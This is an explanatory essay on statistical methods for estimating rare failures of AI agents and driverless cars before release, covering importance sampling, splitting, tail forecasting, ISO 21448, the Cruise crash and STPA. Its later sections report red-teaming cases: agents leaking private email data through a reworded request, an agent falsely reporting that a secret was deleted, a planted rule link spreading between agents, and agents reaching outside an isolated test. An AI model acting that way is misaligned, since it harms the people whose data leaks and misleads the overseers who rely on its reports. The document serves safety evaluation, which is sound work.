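Reports on AI safety tests often give the number of cases instead of a coverage figure. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 cases in which an AI agent might pursue a harmful aim while evading a monitor. The cases cover four areas of risk, with five scenarios in each area and 20 versions of each scenario. The versions differ "only in surface details", such as the context of the task.

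The versions help estimate how often a model fails in one scenario and check whether a failure depends on a particular phrase. They are much less useful for estimating how often it fails across different situations, because a model that fails one version will probably fail many of the others. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two versions of the same scenario, the 400 cases provide as much information as 400 / (1 + 19ρ) independent ones. The term 1 + 19ρ has the same form as the one for the fleet of 1,000 agents. The table shows the effect for a model that fails 30 percent of the time.

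| Correlation between versions | Equivalent independent cases | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 138 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.4 points |
| 1 | 20 | 10.2 points |

Even these standard errors are valid only if the 20 scenarios are a random sample of all relevant situations, but the researchers designed them. Each scenario combines one of five motives, one of three harmful capabilities and one of five ways to evade monitoring, which allows 75 combinations, so 20 scenarios can cover at most 27 percent of them. They also cannot pair every motive with every way to evade monitoring, which would take at least 25 scenarios. Writing more versions of the existing 20 would not add any combinations.

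## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A company with 400 test cases can roughly measure a failure rate of 30 percent, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. If its product handles a billion conversations a day, that failure will occur about 1,000 times a day. To estimate such a rate before release, testers need either an enormous number of runs or a way to learn more from each one.

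### What a clean record proves

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability of failure per run, p, is about 3/n. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a higher failure rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 1,000.

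The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses this calculation to estimate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often.

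Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the RAND figure, which assumes no deaths. If we count a motorcyclist who died after running into the back of a Waymo car, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo changed its software over those miles.

Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it, because the precision depends on the number of failures observed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20 percent of the true rate, at 95 percent confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

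OpenAI's deployment simulation has the same problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and say that a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to show it. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent, and raising that to 95 percent would take 30 million conversations.

The 3/n rule also assumes that testers notice a failure the first time it happens. For OpenAI's clean audit of GPT-5.4 conversations, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.0004 percent, about a seventh of the one the researchers claimed. Their bound is higher because they assumed that recognising a new kind of misbehaviour takes ten examples, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. It is therefore more realistic for failures that nobody has described in advance.

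### Importance sampling

Testers can avoid most of these runs if they know which conditions lead to a failure. In importance sampling, they make those conditions more common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. Each run x gets a weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of its events in reality and Q(x) is their probability in the altered simulation. The estimate from n runs is:

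p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all runs that failed

Suppose a refund agent pays a customer twice if the database stalls just after the payment and the customer repeats the claim at the same moment. The stall and the repeated claim each occur in one conversation in 1,000, independently of each other, so the probability p of a double payment is one in a million. To estimate p with a relative error of 10 percent, testers need to see about 100 double payments, which takes about 100 million ordinary runs.

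Now the testers raise the probability of each event to 1 in 10, so that 1 run in 100 ends in a double payment. Each run with a double payment gets a weight of (0.001/0.1)², or 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs they see about 100 double payments, so their estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10 percent, but the testers needed only one ten-thousandth as many runs.

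Adaptive stress testing steers a simulation towards failures, which leaves testers with a biased sample. Importance sampling corrects the bias by weighting each run according to how much more likely the simulation made its events. The correction still depends on the testers' estimates of how likely those events are in deployment. Suppose a database stalls during 1 in 1,000 insurance claims, and one in ten customers affected by a stall repeats the claim. A stall and a repeated claim then occur together in 1 in 10,000 claims, but testers who assume the two events are independent will underestimate that rate. More runs would make their estimate more precise without correcting this error.

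### The failure route that nobody made more common

Suppose the refund agent also pays twice whenever its server restarts in the middle of a conversation, because it forgets that it has already paid. A restart happens in 1 conversation in 100,000. The true rate of double payments is therefore about 11 in a million, not 1. The testers didn't think of restarts, so the simulation includes them only at their natural frequency. In 10,000 runs, the possible results are these:

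| What happens in the 10,000 runs | Chance | Estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| No restart | 90% | 1 |
| A restart in a run without a stall or a repeated claim | 8% | 124 |
| A restart only in runs with a stall or a repeated claim | 2% | 2 |

In nine out of ten studies, the testers report one double payment per million, with an apparent error of 10 percent, when the true rate is 11 times that. If a restart occurs, it is usually in an otherwise ordinary run, which has a weight of about 1.2 instead of 1/10,000. That single run pushes the estimate to 11 times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many such studies would be correct, but hardly any single study would come close.

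Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They point out that a limited number of test estimates can miss the rare, large errors, so a method may look accurate only because nobody repeated it often enough. Mathematically, importance sampling requires only that everything that can happen in reality has some chance of happening in the altered simulation. The refund simulation meets that condition because restarts occur in it.

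The testers can check their estimate by adding ordinary runs. In a million of them, they would expect one double payment if the estimate were right, but they would see about 11. A million runs is much more work than the 10,000 altered runs, but only about a ninth of the 9 million that plain sampling would need to measure the true rate with a 10 percent error. Neither ordinary nor altered runs will help if the simulation contains no restarts.

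### Multilevel splitting

When a failure builds up gradually, testers can estimate its probability in stages, a method called multilevel splitting. They might simulate 1,000 evenings of a robotaxi fleet and keep the 100 in which the most cars were standing still. The number of stopped cars that separates these 100 from the rest is the first level. They copy each of the 100 evenings from the moment it reached that level, and continue the copies with new random draws until they again have 1,000 evenings. Then they keep the worst 100 of those, and so on. If one evening in ten passes each level, the probability of passing six levels is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and estimating it takes about 6,000 runs.

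Splitting doesn't require testers to know what causes the failure, but they need a way to measure how close a run has come to failing. For a traffic jam, they can count the standing cars. Such a measure is harder to find for an agent that deletes a customer's database with one command after an otherwise normal conversation. The copies also share their early history, so 1,000 evenings at the last level may all descend from two or three of the original ones. The estimate is then much less certain than one from 1,000 independent runs.

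*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers looked for very long replies and, in the open models, also for replies that repeat themselves. Both failures waste computing power and have an obvious measure of how close a reply is to failing. The method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it. The researchers report probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations.

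Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts with a program that draws random numbers and turns them into text using a second language model's vocabulary, rather than taking prompts from users. The estimated probabilities varied considerably with the choice of that second model, and the researchers say that the estimates are not forecasts of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment. The estimates can be used to compare models on the same artificial set of prompts.

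### Training traffic to be dangerous

Driving involves a vast number of possible situations, and crashes are very rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that these are different problems. The first is the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations explodes as testers add factors. The paper calls the second the curse of rarity. Because almost none of the data contain the event of interest, testers need dramatically more data as the event becomes rarer, even in a simulation with a single factor. Rarity also hampers machine learning, because a program trained on a million uneventful miles gets hardly any indication of which actions lead to a crash.

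Feng, Sun and colleagues address this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They train the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in sharply, more often than human drivers do. Data on how people really drive supplies the probabilities used to reweight the results.

Before training, the researchers remove the stretches of data in which nothing dangerous could happen and join what remains, which makes the data "dense". According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, this discards the long periods when other road users behave as expected but keeps moments such as a driver running a red light.

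In the test itself, the simulated cars also need to behave normally except in a few critical moments, because each altered decision multiplies the run's weight. If a simulation altered 100 successive decisions by 10 percent each, the weight of a run could in practice be off by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, depending on which decisions the cars made. A handful of runs would then determine the estimate.

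Feng and colleagues report in *Nature* that their method evaluated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary traffic simulation. They also tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. They describe the acceleration as "without loss of unbiasedness", meaning that the results agree on average with those from the same traffic model without acceleration. The results may still differ from those on real roads, where other drivers may do things that the model leaves out.

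Designers of such tests must also predict which moves will endanger a particular car, and they usually do so with a simpler stand-in for it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses differences between the stand-in and the real car. If the stand-in easily handles a motorcycle between lanes but the real car does not, the test won't make motorcycles more common. The paper's method therefore learns during testing where the two differ most and adjusts the traffic accordingly. This should correct for differences that show up in some of the runs, but it can't do much about a weakness that never appears in them.

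### Unsafe copies of a language model

A language model's failure can be rare for two reasons. Few users may send the prompt that causes it, or the model may answer the same prompt badly only once in thousands of attempts because it samples its words partly at random. Importance sampling can help estimate the probability of the second kind of failure if testers can find a version of the model that fails more often.

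*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering to create a copy of the model that gives more harmful replies. The researchers find the difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and add it while the model writes. To get each reply's weight, they divide the probability that the original model would write exactly the same words by the probability under the steered copy. To keep the two models close, they can blend the models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the opening words.

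In tests on models with up to about 14 billion parameters, the method needed only 500 to 1,000 samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It could estimate a harmful-reply probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5 percent chance of including even one harmful reply.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply. For one question to the model Phi-4 about making a person feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 in a trillion. For a rewording that asked for ways to "belittle" someone, it was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. The researchers confirmed by ordinary sampling that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful replies sooner.

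The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples could not confirm the very low estimates. It left out every question for which those samples contained no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. An estimate of 5 in a trillion may be right, but the steered copy would produce the same low number if it missed the most common way Phi-4 gives a harmful reply to that question.

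Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event, instead of steering the model, and monitored the weights during training so that the copy didn't concentrate on a few easy ways of producing it. They chose more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, many of them the presence of a particular piece of text. For such events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

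Even so, the remaining errors were large. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates for these events were within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, or a factor of about 16. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to tell whether a new version is twice as safe as the old one. The two models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method takes so many samples. The method has not yet been shown to be as accurate for events such as an agent deleting a production database.

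Both methods need access to the model's parameters, which normally only the developer has. For deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which OpenAI could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correct the estimated failure rates for the oversampling. The estimate would cover variation in what users ask as well as in what the model replies.

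### Forecasting from the worst queries

Importance sampling estimates the probability of rare failures by producing them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict rare failures from a test in which none have occurred. They start with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Two queries that have received only harmless replies may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million, and counting failures would not reveal this difference.

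The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

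This means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is one half, so the exponent goes from −8 to −4, −2 and −1.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
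| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but the tester would still expect the first 100,000 users to send a query that fails 10 percent of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the few data points it is based on. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

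Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, made a forecast from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling replies. This probability is quick to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information.

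The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to make predictions about 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28 percent of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses were on very small probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02.

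A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term from the instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The method also did well in a test with 100,000 different system prompts at predicting how likely the worst prompt was to produce a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, though only on multiple-choice questions.

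Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier than it sounds because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split would have put versions of the same question in both.

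### When the tail behaves differently

Extrapolation assumes that the worst cases after release will have the same cause as the worst cases in the test. This assumption fails for the desk with fifty operators. On calm days, when each car drives for 25 to 50 minutes between requests, the number of cars standing is 1,000 divided by one more than the driving time in minutes. For a driving time of 5 minutes, this formula predicts 167 standing cars, but the actual number is 750. Most of them are standing because of the queue, which doesn't exist on calm days, so no amount of data from those days would improve the forecast.

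Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their evaluation sets, and drew both from the same source. They argue that a forecast for billions of queries needs only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. The extra distance on the graph is small, but a wider population of users may also bring new languages, new tools or attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Williams and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own proposal. If a new model can do things its predecessor could not, old conversations may never trigger the resulting failures, however OpenAI samples them.

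Dependent runs cause a different error. In the fleet of 1,000 agents that share one model, all the agents fail together in 1 condition out of 100. A tester who runs all 1,000 under a single condition will see no failures 99 times out of 100. The 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below 0.3 percent, although the true rate is 1 percent. Because the agents fail together, the 1,000 runs count as only one when estimating this rate, and the tester would need about 300 different conditions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure.

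Grader errors also limit the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose a model fails once in a million replies, and a grader catches every failure but also flags 1 in 10,000 good replies by mistake. Among 10 million replies, it will flag 10 real failures and about 1,000 false ones, so the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. People can correct this by reading the roughly 1,010 flagged replies. Missed failures are harder to correct for because nobody sees them. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n replies with no flagged failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

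This problem affects one of the more alarming results on rare failures. Angell and colleagues asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it answered each once with its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them over 10,000 attempts. A judge model classified the answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the questions even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

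The judge was probably more accurate than that. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one answer to only 18 percent of the questions, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 50,000. False alarms at that rate would explain only a small part of the result for Llama. But the two models write differently, and the judge may misclassify one model's answers more often than the other's, so someone would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to be sure.

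Importance sampling makes false alarms more damaging. In the refund simulation, each real double payment has a weight of 1/10,000, but a false alarm in an ordinary run has a weight of about 1.2. One false alarm in 10,000 runs would count for more than all 100 real failures together and would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to 124 in a million. A real double payment caused by a server restart that nobody had thought of would have the same effect, so the testers have to read the run to find out which has happened.

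## Failures that no scenario contains

The server restarts that made the refund agent pay twice were rare in the simulation, but if the programmers had left them out, no number of runs would have exposed the double payments. A simulator cannot produce a failure that depends on something missing from the model. The missing element may be a cause, such as the restart, or an actor, such as a customer's AI agent that files claims all night. It may also be a channel, such as a shared notes file through which one refund agent's mistake reaches the others.

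Testers can distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one by trying to stage it by hand. If some choice of starting conditions and random draws produces the failure, it is rare, and importance sampling or splitting can help estimate its rate. If someone has to write new code first, the simulator could never have produced it. This check works only for failures somebody has already thought of.

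The real failure rate is the sum of two rates, one for failures the simulator can produce and one for those it can't. Three million runs of an accurate simulator without a failure put an upper bound of about one in a million on the first rate. If a channel missing from the simulator causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 real conversations, the real rate is at least 100 times that bound, and more runs would not reveal it.

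### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm a vehicle can cause even when nothing in it has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies two sources of such harm, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Either can stay harmless until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, makes the vehicle behave dangerously.

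The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The refund agent provides an example of each.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a customer claims once for a late parcel | Area 2: the database stalls and the customer repeats the claim |
| Unknown | Area 4: a customer writes in a dialect nobody tested, and the agent copes | Area 3: the server restarts just after a payment |

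Developers evaluate known unsafe scenarios one by one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they must also show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. When testing uncovers an unsafe scenario, that scenario moves from area 3 (unknown unsafe) to area 2 (known unsafe).

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Suppose area 3 contains 100 scenarios. Ninety-nine of them each occur once in 10 million conversations, and the other occurs once in 10,000. Developers who find only the 99 rarer scenarios have emptied almost the whole area, but about 91 percent of the failures remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous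 scenarios exist or how probable they are.

Area 3 also includes failures that are rare in the simulator and failures that it cannot produce. Running more simulations gradually moves the rare ones into area 2 but has no effect on the others.

### The coverage argument

A company that presents thousands of clean runs as evidence of safety relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The scenario set contains the situations that matter.
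2. The runs sample those situations well.
3. The monitor recognises a failure when it occurs.
4. The simulated parts interact as the real ones do.

Therefore, the remaining risk is low.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the company is 90 percent sure of each one, and the possible mistakes are independent, it can be only 66 percent sure (0.9⁴) that all four hold. Extra runs strengthen only the second premise. A high coverage figure, by whichever measure, provides little evidence for the third or fourth.

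### A pedestrian under the car

The Cruise accident shows how the first premise can fail. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

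The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm that investigated for Cruise identified no hardware or software failure, so the accident falls under ISO 21448. In the standard's terms, the triggering condition was a person low on the ground in front of the car.

Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman points out that, according to the engineering report, the car could have avoided her completely by braking the moment she entered its lane, although Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably" struck her.

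Koopman's account does not make clear whether Cruise had ever simulated such a case before the accident. Afterwards, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and simulating comparable circumstances. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 950 cars in the recall had each driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in about three years. People writing scenarios can easily dismiss an event this rare, even though a large fleet will eventually encounter it.

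### Starting from the loss

The best repair for the first premise is a hazard analysis that starts from the losses to be prevented instead of from a list of situations. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this in four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses, such as an injured pedestrian, and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as a car moving with someone underneath.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. In Cruise's case, the software controls the car, remote staff can intervene, and both depend on what the sensors report.
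3. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example because the sensors can't see under the car.

For the action "move after a collision", the third step leads to the entry "unsafe if a person is under the car". The analysts don't have to imagine how the person got there. Testers can then simulate people under the car in many positions.

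The example benefits from hindsight, but the method has some support. ISO 21448 includes STPA among the ways to find triggering conditions, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024). In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published argument for the safe control of an AI system and found that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to developing and operating AI systems.

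A longer list of possible causes is useful only if it includes the ones that later do harm. STPA gives no probabilities, and analysts can still leave an actor out of the diagram. But it does make them consider both the harm a safety rule prevents and the harm it can cause. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging. Yet cars waiting for such confirmation contributed to the congestion during the December 2025 power cut. STPA's third step would list both moving and standing still as unsafe, in different circumstances. A rule that makes cars wait only after a collision would add few confirmation requests on most days, because collisions are rare.

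### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

Testers who sample runs at random can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 25 types appear exactly once in 10,000 runs, the estimate is 25 / 10,000, or 0.25 percent. Ecologists use the same mathematics to study undiscovered species, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing.

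The estimate works because the next run is in almost the same position as a run removed at random from the 10,000. Each is a random draw compared with about 10,000 others from the same source. If no run shows more than one type of failure, exactly 25 of the 10,000 runs show a type that is absent from the other 9,999, so the next run has about a 25 in 10,000 chance of showing a new type. Types that have appeared many times don't affect the estimate, because another appearance would not be new.

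A type with probability p per run has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of first appearing in run n. Summing this over all types gives the expected chance that run n produces a new type. The expected number of types seen exactly once in n runs is n times that sum, so dividing the observed number by n gives an estimate of that chance.

The reasoning holds only for runs of the same simulator with the same mix of scenarios, not for real conversations. A failure that requires an actor the simulator leaves out has zero probability in every run, so it can never be among the 25 types used to estimate how much remains unseen. If the developer replaces the AI model, the testers have to start counting again.

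The estimate also ignores severity. The next new type of failure could be a misspelled name or a deleted database. The estimate also depends on how testers define a type. If 20 of the 25 were variations on the agent misreading a date, testers could count them as one type that appeared 20 times. Only five types would then have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would fall to 0.05 percent even though the agent had not improved. Testers should set their categories before the runs and report the most severe new types separately.

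### When an attacker chooses the sample

Random sampling can describe ordinary use well and still mislead, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, access to a chat server and broad control over their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The researchers looked for failures that nobody had listed and did not try to estimate failure rates.

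One agent refused when someone other than its owner asked for a Social Security number contained in an email. But it handed over everything when asked for the whole email, including the number, bank details and medical information. Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary requests asks for the whole email in this way. A large random sample of requests would correctly put the leak rate at about 1 in 100,000, but a thief who discovers the trick will use it every time.

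Reweighting ordinary traffic can't correct this, because the thief's choice depends on the flaw. It is better to report both the failure rate in ordinary use and how much time and skill people needed to attack the system successfully.

### A deleted email that was still there

The same study provides a counterexample to the third premise. A researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed the agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole local email setup, and did so when the researcher approved. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

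The agent had left the secret in place and cut off its own access to email, but a monitor that relied on the agent's reports would have recorded a success. The mailbox survived by Shapira and colleagues' own account, although they later describe the agent as having deleted the owner's entire mail server. A monitor can catch this kind of failure by checking the result through a route that the agent doesn't control, such as logging in to the mailbox directly.

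A correct outcome can also hide a failure. Two agents received an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, including the Discord chat account. The agents rightly rejected the story, but they confirmed their judgement by asking that same Discord account whether it was genuine. A thief in control of the account would also have said yes. A monitor that checked only the outcome would pass both agents. Testers could expose the weakness by rerunning the case with the account really stolen and everything else unchanged.

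### Contacts that nobody modelled

The fourth premise can fail when agents interact. In another of the laboratory's cases, someone other than the owner planted a link to an externally editable set of rules in one agent's memory. That agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which extended the attacker's influence to the second agent. Testing each agent separately would have missed this spread.

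Some contacts came from outside the laboratory. The agent that had reset its email posted about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, the team learned that an outside agent had put the posting agent on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. A simulation of the laboratory's six agents would not have included that outside agent.

Contact between agents sometimes helped. After two agents received similar requests to move files, one warned the other that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and both agreed to be more cautious. A simulation that leaves out contact between agents could overestimate some risks as well as underestimate others.

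The OpenAI agents that coordinated in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also reached outside systems from a supposedly isolated test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported this in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR.

*Agents of Chaos* is good evidence that open-ended probing finds failures, but it doesn't show how many of them a simulation would have missed. The leak of the Social Security number needed only one agent and one mailbox, which testers could easily have scripted. The agents also had fewer restrictions than a careful company would impose. Shapira and colleagues make the more modest point that a fixed test limits the agents' permissions and contacts to what its designers can specify and score.

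### Changing who can affect whom

Testers can partly repair the fourth premise by varying the simulation's structure as well as its numbers. In the model of the desk with fifty operators, the numbers include the requests that arrive on an ordinary day, about 20 a minute, and the 50 a minute that the desk can answer, while the structure includes the assumption that a stopped car never gets in another car's way.

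Suppose standing cars do block others, and the blocked cars then ask for help too. If every two standing cars lead to one extra request on average, the total rises to about 38 a minute and the operators still cope. If every ten lead to seven extra requests, the total would reach about 62 a minute, which is more than the operators can answer, so a queue builds up on a day that was safe in the original model. Testers who varied only the time between requests would never have learned that the result for ordinary days depends on the assumption about blocking.

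For the refund agents, testers could switch shared notes on or off, let customers' own agents file claims, or limit the number of human supervisors. With ten such switches, the 13-test covering array described earlier would test every combination of settings for any three. If double payments increase only when the agents share notes, the company knows which channel to measure or close.

Each switch takes programming work, and some combinations may make no sense. More importantly, all 13 versions omit whatever nobody thought of. Their agreement shows that a result doesn't depend much on the assumptions the testers varied, but it provides no evidence about the assumptions that all the versions share.

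### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use can test all four premises together, because real use includes the actors and channels that the simulation left out. ISO 21448 requires this monitoring, which, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), includes checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. Suppose a company forecasts one double payment per million conversations. It would expect 5 in 5 million conversations. If it finds 15, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because a count that high would occur only about once in 4,400 times if the forecast were correct.

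Unlike STPA and structural variation, monitoring doesn't require anyone to imagine the cause of a failure in advance. But someone still has to recognise the failure, and real people are harmed before that happens. Waiting for incidents to accumulate therefore offers no protection against a failure that could kill many people at once.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. About 20 minutes after the crash, the company classified it as minor, and took roughly two hours to raise the rating. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, more than three weeks after the accident and two days after California had suspended its permits. With the information from monitoring, the company could have acted much sooner, but not soon enough to prevent the dragging.

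When a failure unfolds in seconds, the system needs a safe response of its own. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a vehicle should have an acceptably safe response even when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it outside the conditions it was designed for. Cruise's car had a response meant to reduce risk after a collision, but the car dragged the pedestrian while carrying it out. Testers should therefore test such fallbacks in situations where the system is wrong about what just happened, for example when a car has registered a side impact but a person is underneath it.

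## When a simulation result carries over to the real world

Monitoring can show that a forecast was wrong only after release. Before then, an organisation has to judge the simulation's external validity, which is how far its results hold in the real deployment. Neither correct code nor a good fit to past data guarantees this. A program can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave out real events such as server restarts, and a new AI system changes the conditions that produced the past data.

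External validity also depends on what the simulation is for. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses an established standard called operational validity. A simulation meets this standard if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the conditions in which people mean to use it. The arithmetic for the desk with fifty operators may be accurate enough to decide how many operators to hire, but it doesn't help decide which stranded car to move first.

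### Two models with the same past

Suppose a company's support desk receives equal numbers of easy and hard cases. Customers with easy cases wait 2 minutes for an answer, and 4 percent of them complain. Customers with hard cases wait 10 minutes, and 20 percent complain. The company is considering an AI assistant that would answer every case in 2 minutes, and two teams simulate the change.

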